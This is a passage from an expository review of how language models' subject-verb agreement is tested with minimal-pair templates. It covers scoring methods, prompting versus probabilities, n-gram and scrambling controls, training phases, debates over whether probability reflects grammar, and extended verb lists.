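| Always singular | 50% | 0% |
| Agree with the most recent noun | 50% | 0% |

A model that agrees with the most recent noun fails every pair, because that noun is the same in both beginnings and the model gives the same answer to each. Random guessing passes 25% of pairs, more than either fixed shortcut, so a lower score is a sign of bias and not just of guessing. A model that follows the first noun still scores 100% on this pattern, so pairs do not catch every shortcut.

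Accuracy on single sentences and accuracy on pairs are not directly comparable. If a model gets a share A of single sentences right, its pair accuracy lies between 2A − 1 and A. A model with 95% accuracy on sentences can score from 90% to 95% on pairs, and one with 50% can score from 0% to 50%. *Learning from Context* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, reports both figures for 800 templates in which only the subject's number changes.

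Neither count measures how strongly the model prefers the right form. To measure that, researchers average the difference between the log-probabilities of the two forms, which *MultiBLiMP 1.0* calls certainty and Yao and colleagues call the agreement gap. The gap and accuracy can move in opposite directions. In Pythia-1b, a billion-parameter model from a family built for research on training, pair accuracy fell from 99.0% early in training to 94.8% at the end, while the gap rose from 3.21 to 3.48.

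To compare two models on the same sentences, Babarytskyi and colleagues use McNemar's test, which counts only the sentences that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If b is the number that only the first model gets right and c the number that only the second gets right, the statistic is (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The test assumes that the sentences are independent, but those from a fully expanded grammar are not. Suppose b is 4 and c is 2. The statistic is 0.17, which is not significant. If each of those sentences occurs in seven near-copies, as some of Marvin and Linzen's do, b becomes 28, c becomes 14, and the statistic rises to 4.02, so the same two-sentence difference appears significant.

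### Asking a chat model for a judgement

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, point out that asking a model which sentence is correct tests an additional ability, because the model must both apply the rule and report the result in answer to a question. They tested three Flan-T5 models from Google, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models from OpenAI. For syntax, they used 735 minimal pairs from two existing collections and either measured the probabilities of the two sentences or asked the model a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?"

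Reading the model's probabilities nearly always gave the best accuracy. Prompts that showed both sentences at once worked better than prompts that asked about one sentence at a time. The further a question was from plain next-word prediction, the less its answers matched the probabilities. Hu and Levy conclude that a failure on a prompted test does not show that the model lacks the rule. They tried only three kinds of prompt, gave no worked examples, and left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface did not provide the probabilities.

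Later results with larger models are partly different. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 minimal pairs, with eight different prompts. Probabilities gave higher accuracy for models below 70 billion parameters, and prompts did from 70 billion up. The two methods still agreed only weakly about which pairs were hard, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. So even when a large model answers well, its answers do not directly report the probabilities it uses to produce text, and any comparison needs separate names for prompted scores and probability scores.

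When a prompt labels the sentences A and B, some models also favour one letter regardless of the sentence it labels. Babarytskyi and colleagues asked 19 models every question twice, swapping the order of the sentences. Ten of the models chose the same sentence both times for fewer than 5% of the questions, so they almost always gave the same letter. Training to follow instructions mattered more than size, since one of the ten had 12 billion parameters, while an instruction-trained model with 4 billion chose the same sentence two times out of three.

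Averaging a model's preferences over the two orders hides its bias toward one label. Suppose a model favors "A" by 3.2 when A is the grammatical sentence and by 2.8 when A is the ungrammatical one. The average favors the grammatical sentence by 0.2, so the test records a correct answer even though the model picks "A" in both orders. One of the 19 models had the third-highest prompted accuracy but chose the same sentence in both orders on fewer than one pair in five. On subject-verb agreement, the models' average prompted accuracy was 83.8%, more than 11 points below their summed-probability score.

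### Marvin and Linzen's results, 2018

Marvin and Linzen trained three models on 90 million words of Wikipedia. The first was a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it using counts of word sequences. The second was an LSTM with two layers of 650 units. The third was an LSTM trained both to predict words and to label each one with a detailed grammatical category that describes how it combines with its neighbors.

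Marvin and Linzen also tested 100 people recruited online. Each person saw 76 pairs, with both sentences on the screen, and chose the more acceptable one. Marvin and Linzen excluded 16 people who made more than one error on ten simple agreement pairs, so the human score on simple sentences comes from people selected partly for getting such sentences right. The human task is also closer to asking a model which sentence is more acceptable than to comparing the probabilities it assigns to them.

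| Pattern | 5-gram | LSTM | LSTM with grammatical labels | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 79% | 94% | 100% | 96% |
| Clause after "knew", "said" or "thought" | 79% | 99% | 93% | 93% |
| Two short verb phrases | 51% | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| Two long verb phrases | 50% | 61% | 81% | 82% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 50% | 57% | 69% | 85% |
| Across a subject relative clause | 50% | 56% | 74% | 88% |
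| Across an object relative clause | 50% | 50% | 57% | 85% |
| Across an object relative clause, no "that" | 50% | 52% | 52% | 82% |
| Inside an object relative clause | 50% | 84% | 89% | 78% |
| Inside an object relative clause, no "that" | 50% | 71% | 81% | 79% |

The 5-gram model scored only 79% even on simple sentences like "The author laughs", because many of the subject-verb combinations never occurred in its training text. For those, it chose the more frequent verb form. The LSTM did much better on these sentences, but its accuracy still depended on the verb. It was always right with "is" and "are" but only 60% of the time with "swims".

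When a phrase or clause separated the verb from its subject, people scored between 82% and 88%, while the plain LSTM scored between 50% and 61%. On verbs inside an object relative clause with "that", the LSTM did better than people, scoring 84% to their 78%. In "The farmer that the parents love swims", for example, "love" comes right after its subject, "parents", and the competing noun, "farmer", is further away. Marvin and Linzen suggest that a competing noun interferes with the network when it is close to the verb, and with people when it is the subject of the main clause.

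The scores by condition in the table below show that an LSTM's 50% score for agreement across an object relative clause does not come from guessing. In each condition label, the first letter gives the number of the subject and the second gives the number of the other noun. All subjects are people.

| Pattern | Scores of | SS | SP | PS | PP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across an object relative clause | LSTM | 83% | 51% | 18% | 50% |
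| Across an object relative clause | People | 96% | 90% | 77% | 80% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | LSTM | 85% | 8% | 33% | 100% |

Since there are only two verb forms, each accuracy also gives the rate at which the network chose the singular. Across an object relative clause containing a singular noun, it chose the singular in 83% of SS sentences and in 82% of PS sentences, where the singular is wrong. When the noun inside the clause was plural, it chose the singular in 51% of SP sentences and 50% of PP sentences. The subject's number made almost no difference. The choice depended on the noun inside the clause and on a general preference for the singular, which Marvin and Linzen compare to the behavior of young children. If two sentences differing only in the subject's number counted as correct only when the network got both right, its accuracy would be between 1% and 34%.

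In the prepositional pattern, by contrast, the network was nearly always wrong in SP and always right in PP, so it chose a plural verb almost every time the nearest noun was plural. The 57% average does not show this. Across an object relative clause, people did worse with plural subjects than with singular ones, even when both nouns were plural, so attractors did not cause all of their mistakes either.

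Marvin and Linzen had hoped to show that a syntax test measures something that perplexity, the standard measure of prediction quality, does not. But in their experiment, perplexity ranked the three models in the same order as overall accuracy did. The accuracies by condition are the more lasting result because they point to the rule a network is following.

### The phases of training

Michaelov and Arnett also compared scores by condition as models trained. They used PolyPythia, a collection of Pythia models with ten training runs at each size, each with different random starting values and a different order of training text. Their models had 14 million to 410 million parameters, and copies saved at many points in training let them follow each run from its first steps. A pattern that appears in all ten runs is unlikely to be due to chance in one of them.

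Michaelov and Arnett took sentences from two sources. The first was an agreement test in BIG-bench, a large public collection of language-model tasks, which has simple sentences and sentences like "The athlete near the bikes knows". The second was a 1992 experiment on human speech errors, whose sentences always use the verb "is" or "are". They made simple versions of the 1992 sentences by deleting the prepositional phrase. This gave six conditions: singular and plural subjects alone (S and P), and the four combinations of a singular or plural subject with a singular or plural second noun. They scored each verb given the beginning of its sentence. When a verb was split into several tokens, they summed the tokens' scores, and they analyzed these verbs separately.

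| Phase | "is" and "are" | Other verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | Nearly always "is" | Mostly the plural form |
| Preceding noun | P and PP rise, SP falls | S and SS rise, PS falls |
| Longer context | All conditions improve | All conditions improve |

In the first phase, the models follow the frequency of the verb forms. The Pile, the Pythia models' training text, contains "is" about 2.06 billion times and "are" 816 million times. For the other verbs, the plural is more common. For example, "know" occurs 131 million times and "knows" 11 million. The early preference for the plural was much weaker for "stimulate", which is only about twice as frequent as "stimulates", the smallest ratio among the verbs tested.

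The second phase begins for "is" and "are" between steps 128 and 512, out of 143,000. After it, accuracy rises in every condition for the rest of training.

The average over conditions shows little of this. Always choosing "is" and following the preceding noun both score 50% over the four conditions with a second noun, so a model can switch from one rule to the other without changing its average. Michaelov and Arnett saw little improvement in the average before steps 256 to 512, although the accuracies by condition had already begun to change sharply.

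Michaelov and Arnett suggest that the phases reflect a general order of learning, in which a model first matches how often single words occur, then pairs of words, then groups of three. Consistent with this, the same phases appeared later for verbs whose singular is split into two tokens, where a model must look back past the first token to the noun to choose the second. It is still unclear whether the models count short sequences or gradually learn to use longer contexts. The pattern also varied between verbs and between runs, and it was less stable in the smallest models. Michaelov and Arnett call the work exploratory, and it covers only English and only attractors in prepositional phrases.

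Yao and colleagues used the pair criterion to track ten 410-million-parameter models and Pythia-1b through training. Models in either of the first two phases score near zero by this criterion on sentences with a second noun. Through step 512, no model reached 2%, because all preferred the singular after either subject. At step 2,000, the ten smaller models had a median of 96.9% (range 88.5% to 100%), which fell to 91.7% by the end of training. The fully trained Pythia-1b's remaining errors all involved a second noun of the opposite number, so the attractor effect of the second phase had weakened but not disappeared.

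### How well current models do

Models from 2025 and 2026 get the basic English patterns right most of the time, but some still show the attractor effect. Von der Malsburg and Padó tested eleven models, including two versions of Gemma 3, which Google released in 2025. After a singular subject, the wrong verb was on average about 150 times less probable than the right one if the second noun was also singular, and about 30 times less probable if it was plural. An accuracy score would count both cases as correct. Larger models did a little better, with each tenfold increase in parameters adding about 1.4 bits to the surprisal of wrong verbs.

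More attractors still make the task harder for small models. Studdiford and Misra found that accuracy fell as the number of attractors rose from zero to three in the 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an Alibaba model that also accepts images. Differences between models also persist outside English. *BLiMPPI* (2026) reprints MultiBLiMP results in which six models scored 90.8% to 98.2% on Dutch agreement and 67.8% to 98.4% on Icelandic.

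Published scores on these templates are scarce for the strongest commercial models, partly because their developers seldom give access to the probabilities. The closest evidence comes from comprehension tests. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 both scored 98% on sentences with one clause nested inside another inside a third, where people scored 32%. Both models scored 100% on sentences designed to make readers confuse two nouns, where people scored 37%. The models didn't have to choose a verb form in these tests, but it would be surprising if GPT-5 or its successors failed on "The farmer near the parents smiles". Lappin also reports that a large model did better than people on almost all the nested agreement patterns in one recent comparison.

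The basic templates therefore no longer rank the best models, though they still separate small models, stages of training and scoring methods. Near the top of the scale, scores depend as much on the quality of the test sentences as on the models. *BLiMP-RO* (2026) cites a check on BLiMP, a widely used English benchmark of template-generated pairs from 2020. A majority of raters agreed with the official answer for 96.4% of the pairs, but individual raters did so in only 88.6% of their judgements. Models that score 97% and 99% on such a set may differ only on disputable items.

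Using a language model to remove the bad pairs is risky. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports that models used as checkers flagged few of the pairs that people reject. The pairs they did flag tended to be ones other language models get wrong, so deleting them raises scores without making the test more accurate.

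## Checking that a pass requires sentence structure

A model can choose the right verb by using shortcuts, so passing a test is evidence that it uses sentence structure only if a model with no access to structure fails the same test. In *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, Kodner and Gupta (2020) write that if a model that doesn't capture syntax can pass, "there is no conclusion to be drawn". By syntax they mean the grouping of words into phrases within phrases, as opposed to word order. They note that researchers often skip this check, although Gulordava and colleagues did not.

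Some researchers consider a pass more informative than a failure, because a failure can have many causes, while a single success seems to prove that a network can acquire the rule. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) reply in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* that a success proves this only if nothing except knowledge of the rule can produce it.

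### What each control rules out

If an n-gram model, which relies only on counts of short word sequences, passes a test, familiar word combinations are enough to pass. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues trained two 5-gram models on transcripts of speech to children. One counted sequences of words, and the other counted sequences of word classes, such as noun and verb. They tested both on Zorro, a benchmark of sentence pairs with a child's vocabulary, and compared them with BabyBERTa, a small neural model trained on the same transcripts. BabyBERTa averaged 78.9%, the word model 63.4% and the word-class model 57.6%. But at least one of the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of the 23 sentence patterns, so BabyBERTa's scores on those patterns are weak evidence that it learned grammar.

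The benchmark BLiMP has six patterns for subject-verb agreement, and in four of them the verb directly follows its subject. A 5-gram model trained on 3.1 billion words of news did almost as well on those four as the neural models. It fell far below chance on the other two, which have a distracting noun before the verb. Only success on these two can show that a neural model has learned more than which words tend to occur near each other.

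An n-gram model can also fail because its training text lacks the exact word sequence. In "The farmer near the parents smiles", the four words that a 5-gram model uses to predict the verb include "farmer". But "farmer near the parents" probably never appears in the training text, so the model falls back on shorter sequences such as "the parents", which favor "smile". A 5-gram model that counted word classes would often find the sequence singular noun, preposition, article, plural noun in its training text. It could learn that a singular verb tends to follow, without representing phrases. So if a word-based model fails the test, memorized word combinations are not enough to pass it, but short patterns of word classes might be. Longer material before the verb, as in "The farmer to the side of the parents smiles", puts the subject outside the four-word context of both models.

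Scrambling puts the words of a sentence in random order, which destroys the phrases but keeps the vocabulary. If a model still succeeds, the words alone are enough to find the answer. Scrambling the beginnings of an agreement template turns "The farmer near the parents" and "The farmers near the parent" into jumbles that each have one singular and one plural noun, with nothing to mark the subject. A model that used only whether the nouns were singular or plural could get every congruent sentence right and half of the incongruent ones, for 75% overall. A higher score would mean that the choice of words reveals the subject, as it easily could in the NounPP sentences about boys and cars.

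A researcher can also write a linear heuristic as an explicit rule and calculate its score, as with the six rules for the NounPP pattern above. This needs no training and gives an exact answer, but it covers only the shortcuts someone has thought of. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote one simple rule for each pattern in Zorro and BLiMP. Always choosing the sentence whose third-last word is "the" solves one Zorro pattern perfectly, and looking for "more" or "fewer" solves another. Together the rules scored 94.0% on Zorro and 84.4% on BLiMP. On Zorro's agreement patterns they scored at least 96%, and they missed only "feet" and "children", plurals that don't end in "-s". In all six of BLiMP's agreement patterns the subject is the first noun, so the first-noun rule solves the whole set. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks cannot easily exclude the possibility that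 neural models use such rules, but they don't claim that the models do.

The last control changes the text before the test sentence. Models learn from long passages, but testers usually score each sentence alone. *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues, 2022) adds up to 1,000 tokens of other text before the pairs in BLiMP and SyntaxGym, a smaller handwritten benchmark. The models were GPT-2 and five from Meta's OPT family, with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Unrelated Wikipedia sentences made almost no difference to the scores at any length, so the results don't depend on testing each sentence alone.

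Related context sentences did change the scores. Grammatical sentences from the same test pattern raised accuracy by up to 20 points. Ungrammatical ones from the same pattern, once they filled more than 700 tokens, lowered it by more than 70 points in the largest OPT model, to far below chance. Ungrammatical sentences from other patterns lowered it by at most about 20 points. Sinha and colleagues found that shared words and shared grammatical relations did not explain the effect. They attribute it to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from the text it is currently reading. A tester should therefore score template sentences one at a time, because in a long list the earlier sentences become context with matching structure for the later ones. A model can consistently prefer the wrong form only if something in it, whether a rule or a shortcut, distinguishes the wrong form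 from the right one, so the drop below chance is not evidence that the models lack the rule.

### A test that models without syntax passed

Kodner and Gupta applied two of these controls to the study in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations* (Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen, 2019) and got positive results from both. That study used syntactic priming rather than an agreement test. Syntactic priming is a method from psychology based on the finding that people who have just encountered a sentence structure expect to encounter it again.

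Prasad and colleagues wrote templates for seven sentence types. Five contained a relative clause, and the other two used the same words but joined two verb phrases with "and". They filled the slots from lists of 223 verbs, 164 nouns, 24 adverbs and 78 adjectives, and kept the combinations plausible. Optional adjectives and adverbs varied the word order a little. For each type they made five pairs of sets. Each pair had one set of 20 sentences for priming and one of 50 for testing, with almost no content words in common.

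Prasad and colleagues tested 75 LSTMs that differed in size and training text. To prime a model, they continued its training on the 20 sentences of one type. They then measured how far surprisal had fallen on the 50 test sentences of each type. Surprisal tends to fall further for types that are more surprising to begin with, so the researchers removed that effect statistically. For all seven types, surprisal fell more on new sentences of the same type than on sentences of other types. Relative clauses also primed other relative clauses more than they primed sentences with "and". The researchers concluded that the models track abstract properties of sentences, such as whether a clause has a gap where a noun would normally stand.

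Kodner and Gupta repeated the experiment with n-gram models that used sequences of up to four words. These models give no extra weight to recent text, so 20 new sentences hardly affect a large model. Kodner and Gupta therefore trained 20 smaller models, each on a different part of a Wikipedia collection. In a separate experiment, they kept the original LSTMs and scrambled the word order of the priming sentences but not the test sentences. The table shows whether each baseline reproduced the stronger priming within a type.

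| Sentence type | Example | N-gram model | LSTM, scrambled priming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause | The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the country | yes | yes |
| The same without "that" | The conspiracy the employee welcomed divided the country | yes | yes |
| Passive relative clause | The conspiracy that was welcomed by the employee divided the country | reversed | yes |
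| The same without "that was" | The conspiracy welcomed by the employee divided the country | yes | yes |
| Subject relative clause | The employee that welcomed the conspiracy searched the buildings | yes | yes |
| "And", words as in the object and passive types | The conspiracy welcomed the employee and divided the country | yes, but not significant | yes |
| "And", words as in the subject type | The employee welcomed the conspiracy and searched the buildings | yes | no |

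Each baseline showed the effect in six of the seven types, though one of the n-gram model's six differences was not statistically significant. Both baselines also showed stronger priming between types that shared the passive or the omission of "that" than between types that shared neither feature.

When Kodner and Gupta compared relative clauses as a group with sentences joined by "and", the n-gram baseline showed the expected effect only after priming with "and", and the scrambled LSTM baseline showed it only after priming with relative clauses. The n-gram model uses short word sequences, while the scrambled sentences preserve only vocabulary. Kodner and Gupta suggest that these two kinds of information together produce the larger effect in the original study.

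They trace the problem to the templates. Unlike natural text, which is varied, sentences from one template repeat the same surface features, and a model can respond to those instead of the structure. For example, an object relative clause often contains "that the", while a subject relative clause never does. Requiring plausible sentences adds another regularity, because verbs that suit one template tend to behave alike elsewhere in the training text. The original study also set no minimum effect size. Both baselines produced weaker priming than the original LSTMs, but the criterion required only that surprisal fall more within a type than across types, so a tiny difference could meet it.

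The n-gram result is the stronger of the two. The scrambled LSTMs had already learned from ordinary Wikipedia text, so they may well have had some knowledge of syntax. Their result shows that the priming sentences can produce the effect without syntax, but it doesn't show that a network with no knowledge of syntax would produce it.

Kodner and Gupta propose setting a success criterion that the baselines fail and using implausible sentences, in which vocabulary is less informative. They also suggest placing syntactically hard sentences inside a practical task, such as answering questions, where a model without syntax would give wrong answers.

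### Why an agreement test is harder to pass by accident

Kodner and Gupta extend their warning to template tests in general, including those for agreement, but their experiments cover only priming. The priming measure is also not clearly related to agreement accuracy. Prasad and colleagues expected networks with more abstract priming to do better on Marvin and Linzen's agreement sentences, but found no evidence that they did.

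The priming test compares sentence types that differ in their words and word order, so a model can tell them apart by surface features. An agreement test guards against this because the words before the verb are the same for both verb forms, and the conditions cancel out local cues. "Near the parents" comes before "smiles" in the SP condition and before "smile" in the PP condition. A model that uses only those three words must choose the same verb form in both, so it gets exactly one right. The same holds for SS and PS, so such a model scores 50% over the four conditions, as the 5-gram model did on all of Marvin and Linzen's patterns with a phrase or clause between subject and verb.

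Agreement tests also don't update the model, and they score each sentence separately, so the model can't learn from the other test sentences. The priming study, by contrast, updated the model on 20 sentences from a template before the test, so the model could learn that template's regularities. Regular templates are still a risk in agreement tests, because a shortcut that the model learned from ordinary text may work for thousands of sentences with the same pattern.

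The failure of Marvin and Linzen's 5-gram model shows that a model needs information from further back than the last few words. It does not show that good performance requires syntactic representations, as they took it to suggest. For every sentence with a prepositional phrase, a model can get that information by remembering the number of the first noun, without representing phrases.

### From right choices to sentence structure

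Inferring a hierarchical representation from a high score takes several steps, and each needs more evidence than the one before. The first step is to establish that the model chose the right verb form in the tested conditions. A high score is enough to show this for the words and patterns in the test, provided that the scoring is sound and the score is high in every condition.

The next claim is that the model does not rely on certain named shortcuts. High accuracy in both SP and PS rules out every shortcut in the earlier table for the NounPP pattern except the first-noun rule. Ruling that one out requires a pattern such as "The bankers knew the officer smiles". A well-designed template test can fully support this claim, but only for shortcuts that make wrong predictions somewhere in the test.

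Concluding that the model follows one general rule is a much larger step, because a different shortcut for each pattern would produce the same score. One such patchwork solves all of Marvin and Linzen's agreement patterns without referring to phrases or clauses. The verb agrees with the first noun, unless it comes right after a noun separated from the first only by "the", "that the", "knew the", "said the" or "thought the", in which case it agrees with the nearer noun. This rule gives "smiles" after "The farmer near the parents", "love" after "The farmer that the parents", and "smiles" after "The bankers knew the officer".

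The patchwork is contrived, and nobody has shown that a neural network uses it. But there is no particular reason for a network trained on examples to learn one general rule rather than several local ones that work equally well. Sentences that the local rules were not built for can distinguish the two. For example, the patchwork fails on "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds", where it picks "keys" and so gives "hold" instead of "holds". Each new pattern that a model passes without further training makes a patchwork less likely, because the patchwork would need a longer list of exceptions. New words instead test whether the rule works for any noun and verb or only for familiar ones.

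Even if a model follows a general rule, it could represent the sentence in different ways. On the hierarchical account, it groups "the farmer near the parents" into one unit with "farmer" as its head. It might instead keep a running record of which nouns still need a verb, updating it at words like "that" and "near", without building a full tree. Both methods are general and usually give the right answers, so they are hard to tell apart from behavior alone. Researchers can look for the grouping in the model's internal states, then alter those states to see whether the choice of verb changes as the hierarchical account predicts.

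Passing a well-controlled template test is therefore evidence that a model chooses the correct verb forms without relying on the shortcuts the test rules out. A pass also makes it more plausible that the model has learned a general rule, and more so the more varied the sentence patterns are. It gives little evidence about the form of the model's internal representation.

### Whether a preference for the right verb is grammatical knowledge

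Researchers who accept all of this still disagree about whether the word "grammar" applies. Baroni concludes that LSTMs must extract fairly abstract syntactic rules because they chose the right verb in nonsense sentences such as "The carrot around the lions for the disasters ... sings". Meaning cannot help in such a sentence, but "carrot" is the first noun, so the example does not rule out the first-noun rule. Baroni also proposes that linguists treat neural networks as theories that predict which sentences speakers accept. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of work on the type of network behind current language models, is similarly positive about their behavior. It reports high accuracy on BLiMP, with better scores for larger models and those trained on more text.

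Critics object that a language model measures how likely a sentence is, while grammar determines whether it is correct. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, give "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" as incorrect but likely, while "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" is correct but very unlikely. A model that represented only likelihood could not capture this difference.

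In *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) tested whether a probability cut-off can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, as it should if probability reflects grammar. They looked for the best cut-off for the probabilities of 13 models on BLiMP and on a second set of sentences. In each case, it classified only 55% to 61% of the sentences correctly. People can judge a sentence without a partner to compare it with, so they consider it a double standard to judge models on pairs and people on single sentences. They add that success on one task does not establish a general ability, just as a clock can show the right time without working properly.

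Hu and colleagues found a similarly poor separation but drew the opposite conclusion. They measured AUC, the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, where 0.5 means no separation. For GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, AUC never exceeded 0.75, even after corrections for sentence length and word frequency, though the same models got about 80% of minimal pairs right. They argue that no cut-off on raw probability could separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences for any language model. Grammatical sentences can be arbitrarily long, and long sentences are improbable, so for every ungrammatical sentence with nonzero probability there are infinitely many less probable grammatical ones. A sentence's message also affects its probability, as "The moon emerge" showed earlier.

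The same reasoning applies to LI-Adger, a benchmark of sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook. Critics such as Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend it because its structures are varied and many people have rated its sentences. A simple trigram model, corrected for word frequency, did as well as the BabyBERTa models on 2,391 pairs from it. Hu and colleagues reply that the two sentences in such a pair often differ in meaning as well as grammar, so a model can lose points for reasons unrelated to grammar.

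On subject-verb agreement, Hu and colleagues have the stronger argument. The two sentences differ only in the verb's number, and likelihood and correctness usually favor the same form. Even in Bock and Miller's experiment, which was designed to provoke errors, speakers made one after fewer than 10% of the incongruent beginnings. Ziv and colleagues themselves accept minimal pairs where acceptability and likelihood are reasonably well aligned, although they warn that a model's preference may reflect a flawed approximation of the rule.

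Ziv and colleagues' own tests also show why success on agreement should not be treated as a measure of grammar in general. They generated 10,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from templates for questions such as "Which boy did you say that Kim hated and that Mary loved yesterday?" and for two other constructions with a displaced question word. Seven of the eight models usually preferred the ungrammatical version. The exception, a 3-billion-parameter Llama, had the most training text, about 9 trillion tokens, compared with 8.6 million for the model with the least. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that more recent versions of ChatGPT seem to handle one of these constructions.

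Another objection draws on the distinction linguists make between competence (what speakers know about their language) and performance (how well they apply it under limits of memory and attention). People find deeply nested sentences hard, but the difficulty grows gradually and looks like a memory limit rather than a missing rule. Ziv and colleagues see no reason to think that more time or working memory would change how current models handle nesting or agreement, so they find no such distinction in the models. This counts against a model as a theory of the human mind, but it does not show that the model ignores structure, since a system with no memory limit could apply the agreement rule more reliably than people do. The objection also applies better to plain next-word predictors than to models such as o3, which work through a question in text before answering and so have something like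 extra time.

Two studies from 2026 look for grammaticality in models' internal states instead of their probabilities. Both use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on those states. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, sampled 50,000 ordinary sentences and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the internal state at the last token. The probe was better than the model's own probabilities at recognizing grammatical sentences on three English benchmarks, including BLiMP. It was worse than probability at picking the more plausible of two grammatical sentences, so it doesn't simply measure how likely a sentence is. A probe trained only on English also worked on other languages. For one Gemma 2 model, it reached an AUC of 0.83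 on Swedish, compared with 0.66 for probability. Wang and colleagues present these results as evidence against the linguist Roni Katzir's claim that the distinction between grammaticality and likelihood is "entirely foreign" to language models.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested 25 models with an even simpler probe. It subtracts the average internal state for ungrammatical sentences from the average for grammatical ones, then classifies a new sentence by which side of a boundary along that direction it falls on. They fitted the probe on LI-Adger and tested it on BLiMP's 67 patterns, counting a pattern as a success if the probe clearly beat one fitted on shuffled labels. The success rate ranged from 13% of patterns in the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, to 94% in one with 14 billion.

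To check that the probe did not rely on sentence probability, Li and Kim fitted it on the least probable grammatical sentences and the most probable ungrammatical ones. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. Probes fitted on one grammatical phenomenon also worked on others, especially in larger models. But in the five models with the strongest signal, successful probes classified only about two thirds of single English sentences correctly.

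These results weaken the claim that language models represent only likelihood, but they do not yet show that the models use sentence structure to decide what is grammatical. A wrong verb is improbable where it occurs, even in a sentence that is probable overall, and a probe may partly detect that low probability. Neither study shows that the signal influences the choice of a verb. Li and Kim write that a link between their grammaticality boundary and the models' representations of syntax "has yet to be established", and suggest checking whether sentences on the ungrammatical side also lack the internal signs of phrase structure.

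## Extending the word lists

Marvin and Linzen's agreement sentences use seven main verbs after nouns for people and seven after nouns for things, and Lakretz and colleagues used 15 verbs in all. The agreement rule is not limited to a fixed list, so "The farmer near the parents" takes a singular verb whether that verb is "smiles", "audits" or newly coined. A model's agreement is lexically independent if it works whatever words fill the slots. A high score on a few dozen words does not establish this, so several groups have kept the sentence patterns and changed the words.

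### From seven verbs to a thousand

In *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) kept the sentence beginnings from Marvin and Linzen's templates and from BLiMP but replaced the short verb lists with a long one. They pooled 3,562 verbs from a frequency list, an annotated corpus and an online verb list. For each model, they then kept only the verbs whose singular and plural forms are both single tokens in its vocabulary. That left 1,265 verbs each for GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and 980 and 1,159 for two versions of BERT. Because the lists differ, the scores cannot be used to rank the models.

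With a list this long, a tester can ask whether the model would get the form right for any verb that might fill the gap. A separate question is whether text that the model writes would contain correct forms, given that it mostly uses verbs to which it gives a high probability. Newman and colleagues define a score for each. Let c be a sentence beginning and L the list of verbs, with v⁺ the correct form of a verb and v⁻ the wrong one:

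Equally weighted score = (number of verbs in L with p(v⁺ | c) > p(v⁻ | c)) / (number of verbs in L)

Model-weighted score = Σ p(v⁺ | c) / Σ [p(v⁺ | c) + p(v⁻ | c)]

The sums run over all verbs in L, and the final score is the average over all beginnings.

Their toy case is "The keys to the cabinet" in a language with only two verbs, "be" and "exist". Suppose a model gives "are" 60%, "is" 10%, "exist" 10% and "exists" 20%. If the test list contains only "be", the model scores 1.0, because "are" beats "is". With both verbs, the equally weighted score is 0.5, since the model gets "be" right and "exist" wrong. The model-weighted score is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, which is the probability that a verb drawn at random from the model's predictions has the right form.

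The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, on Marvin and Linzen's patterns.

| Pattern | Usual test | Equally weighted | Model-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Clause after "knew", "said" or "thought" | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Two verb phrases | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Across a subject relative clause | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
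| Across an object relative clause | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Inside an object relative clause | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

GPT-2 XL scores close to perfect almost everywhere on the usual test, but its score drops by 10 to 24 points when every verb counts equally. The other new score, which weights verbs by the probability the model gives them, can be much higher. After beginnings such as "The bankers knew the officer", GPT-2 XL gets about a third of the verbs wrong, but it gives those verbs little probability, and 96% of the probability it gives to verbs on the list goes to correct forms.

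Models generally do better on verbs they give high probability. On object relative clauses, one version of BERT gave correct forms 91% of the probability it assigned to listed verbs. That share rose to 97% when Newman and colleagues counted only the most probable words, which together make up 60% of the total probability. On verbs in the bottom 0.001% of the distribution, the equally weighted score was below 80%. The extremes contain few usable verbs, so the figures there are rough.

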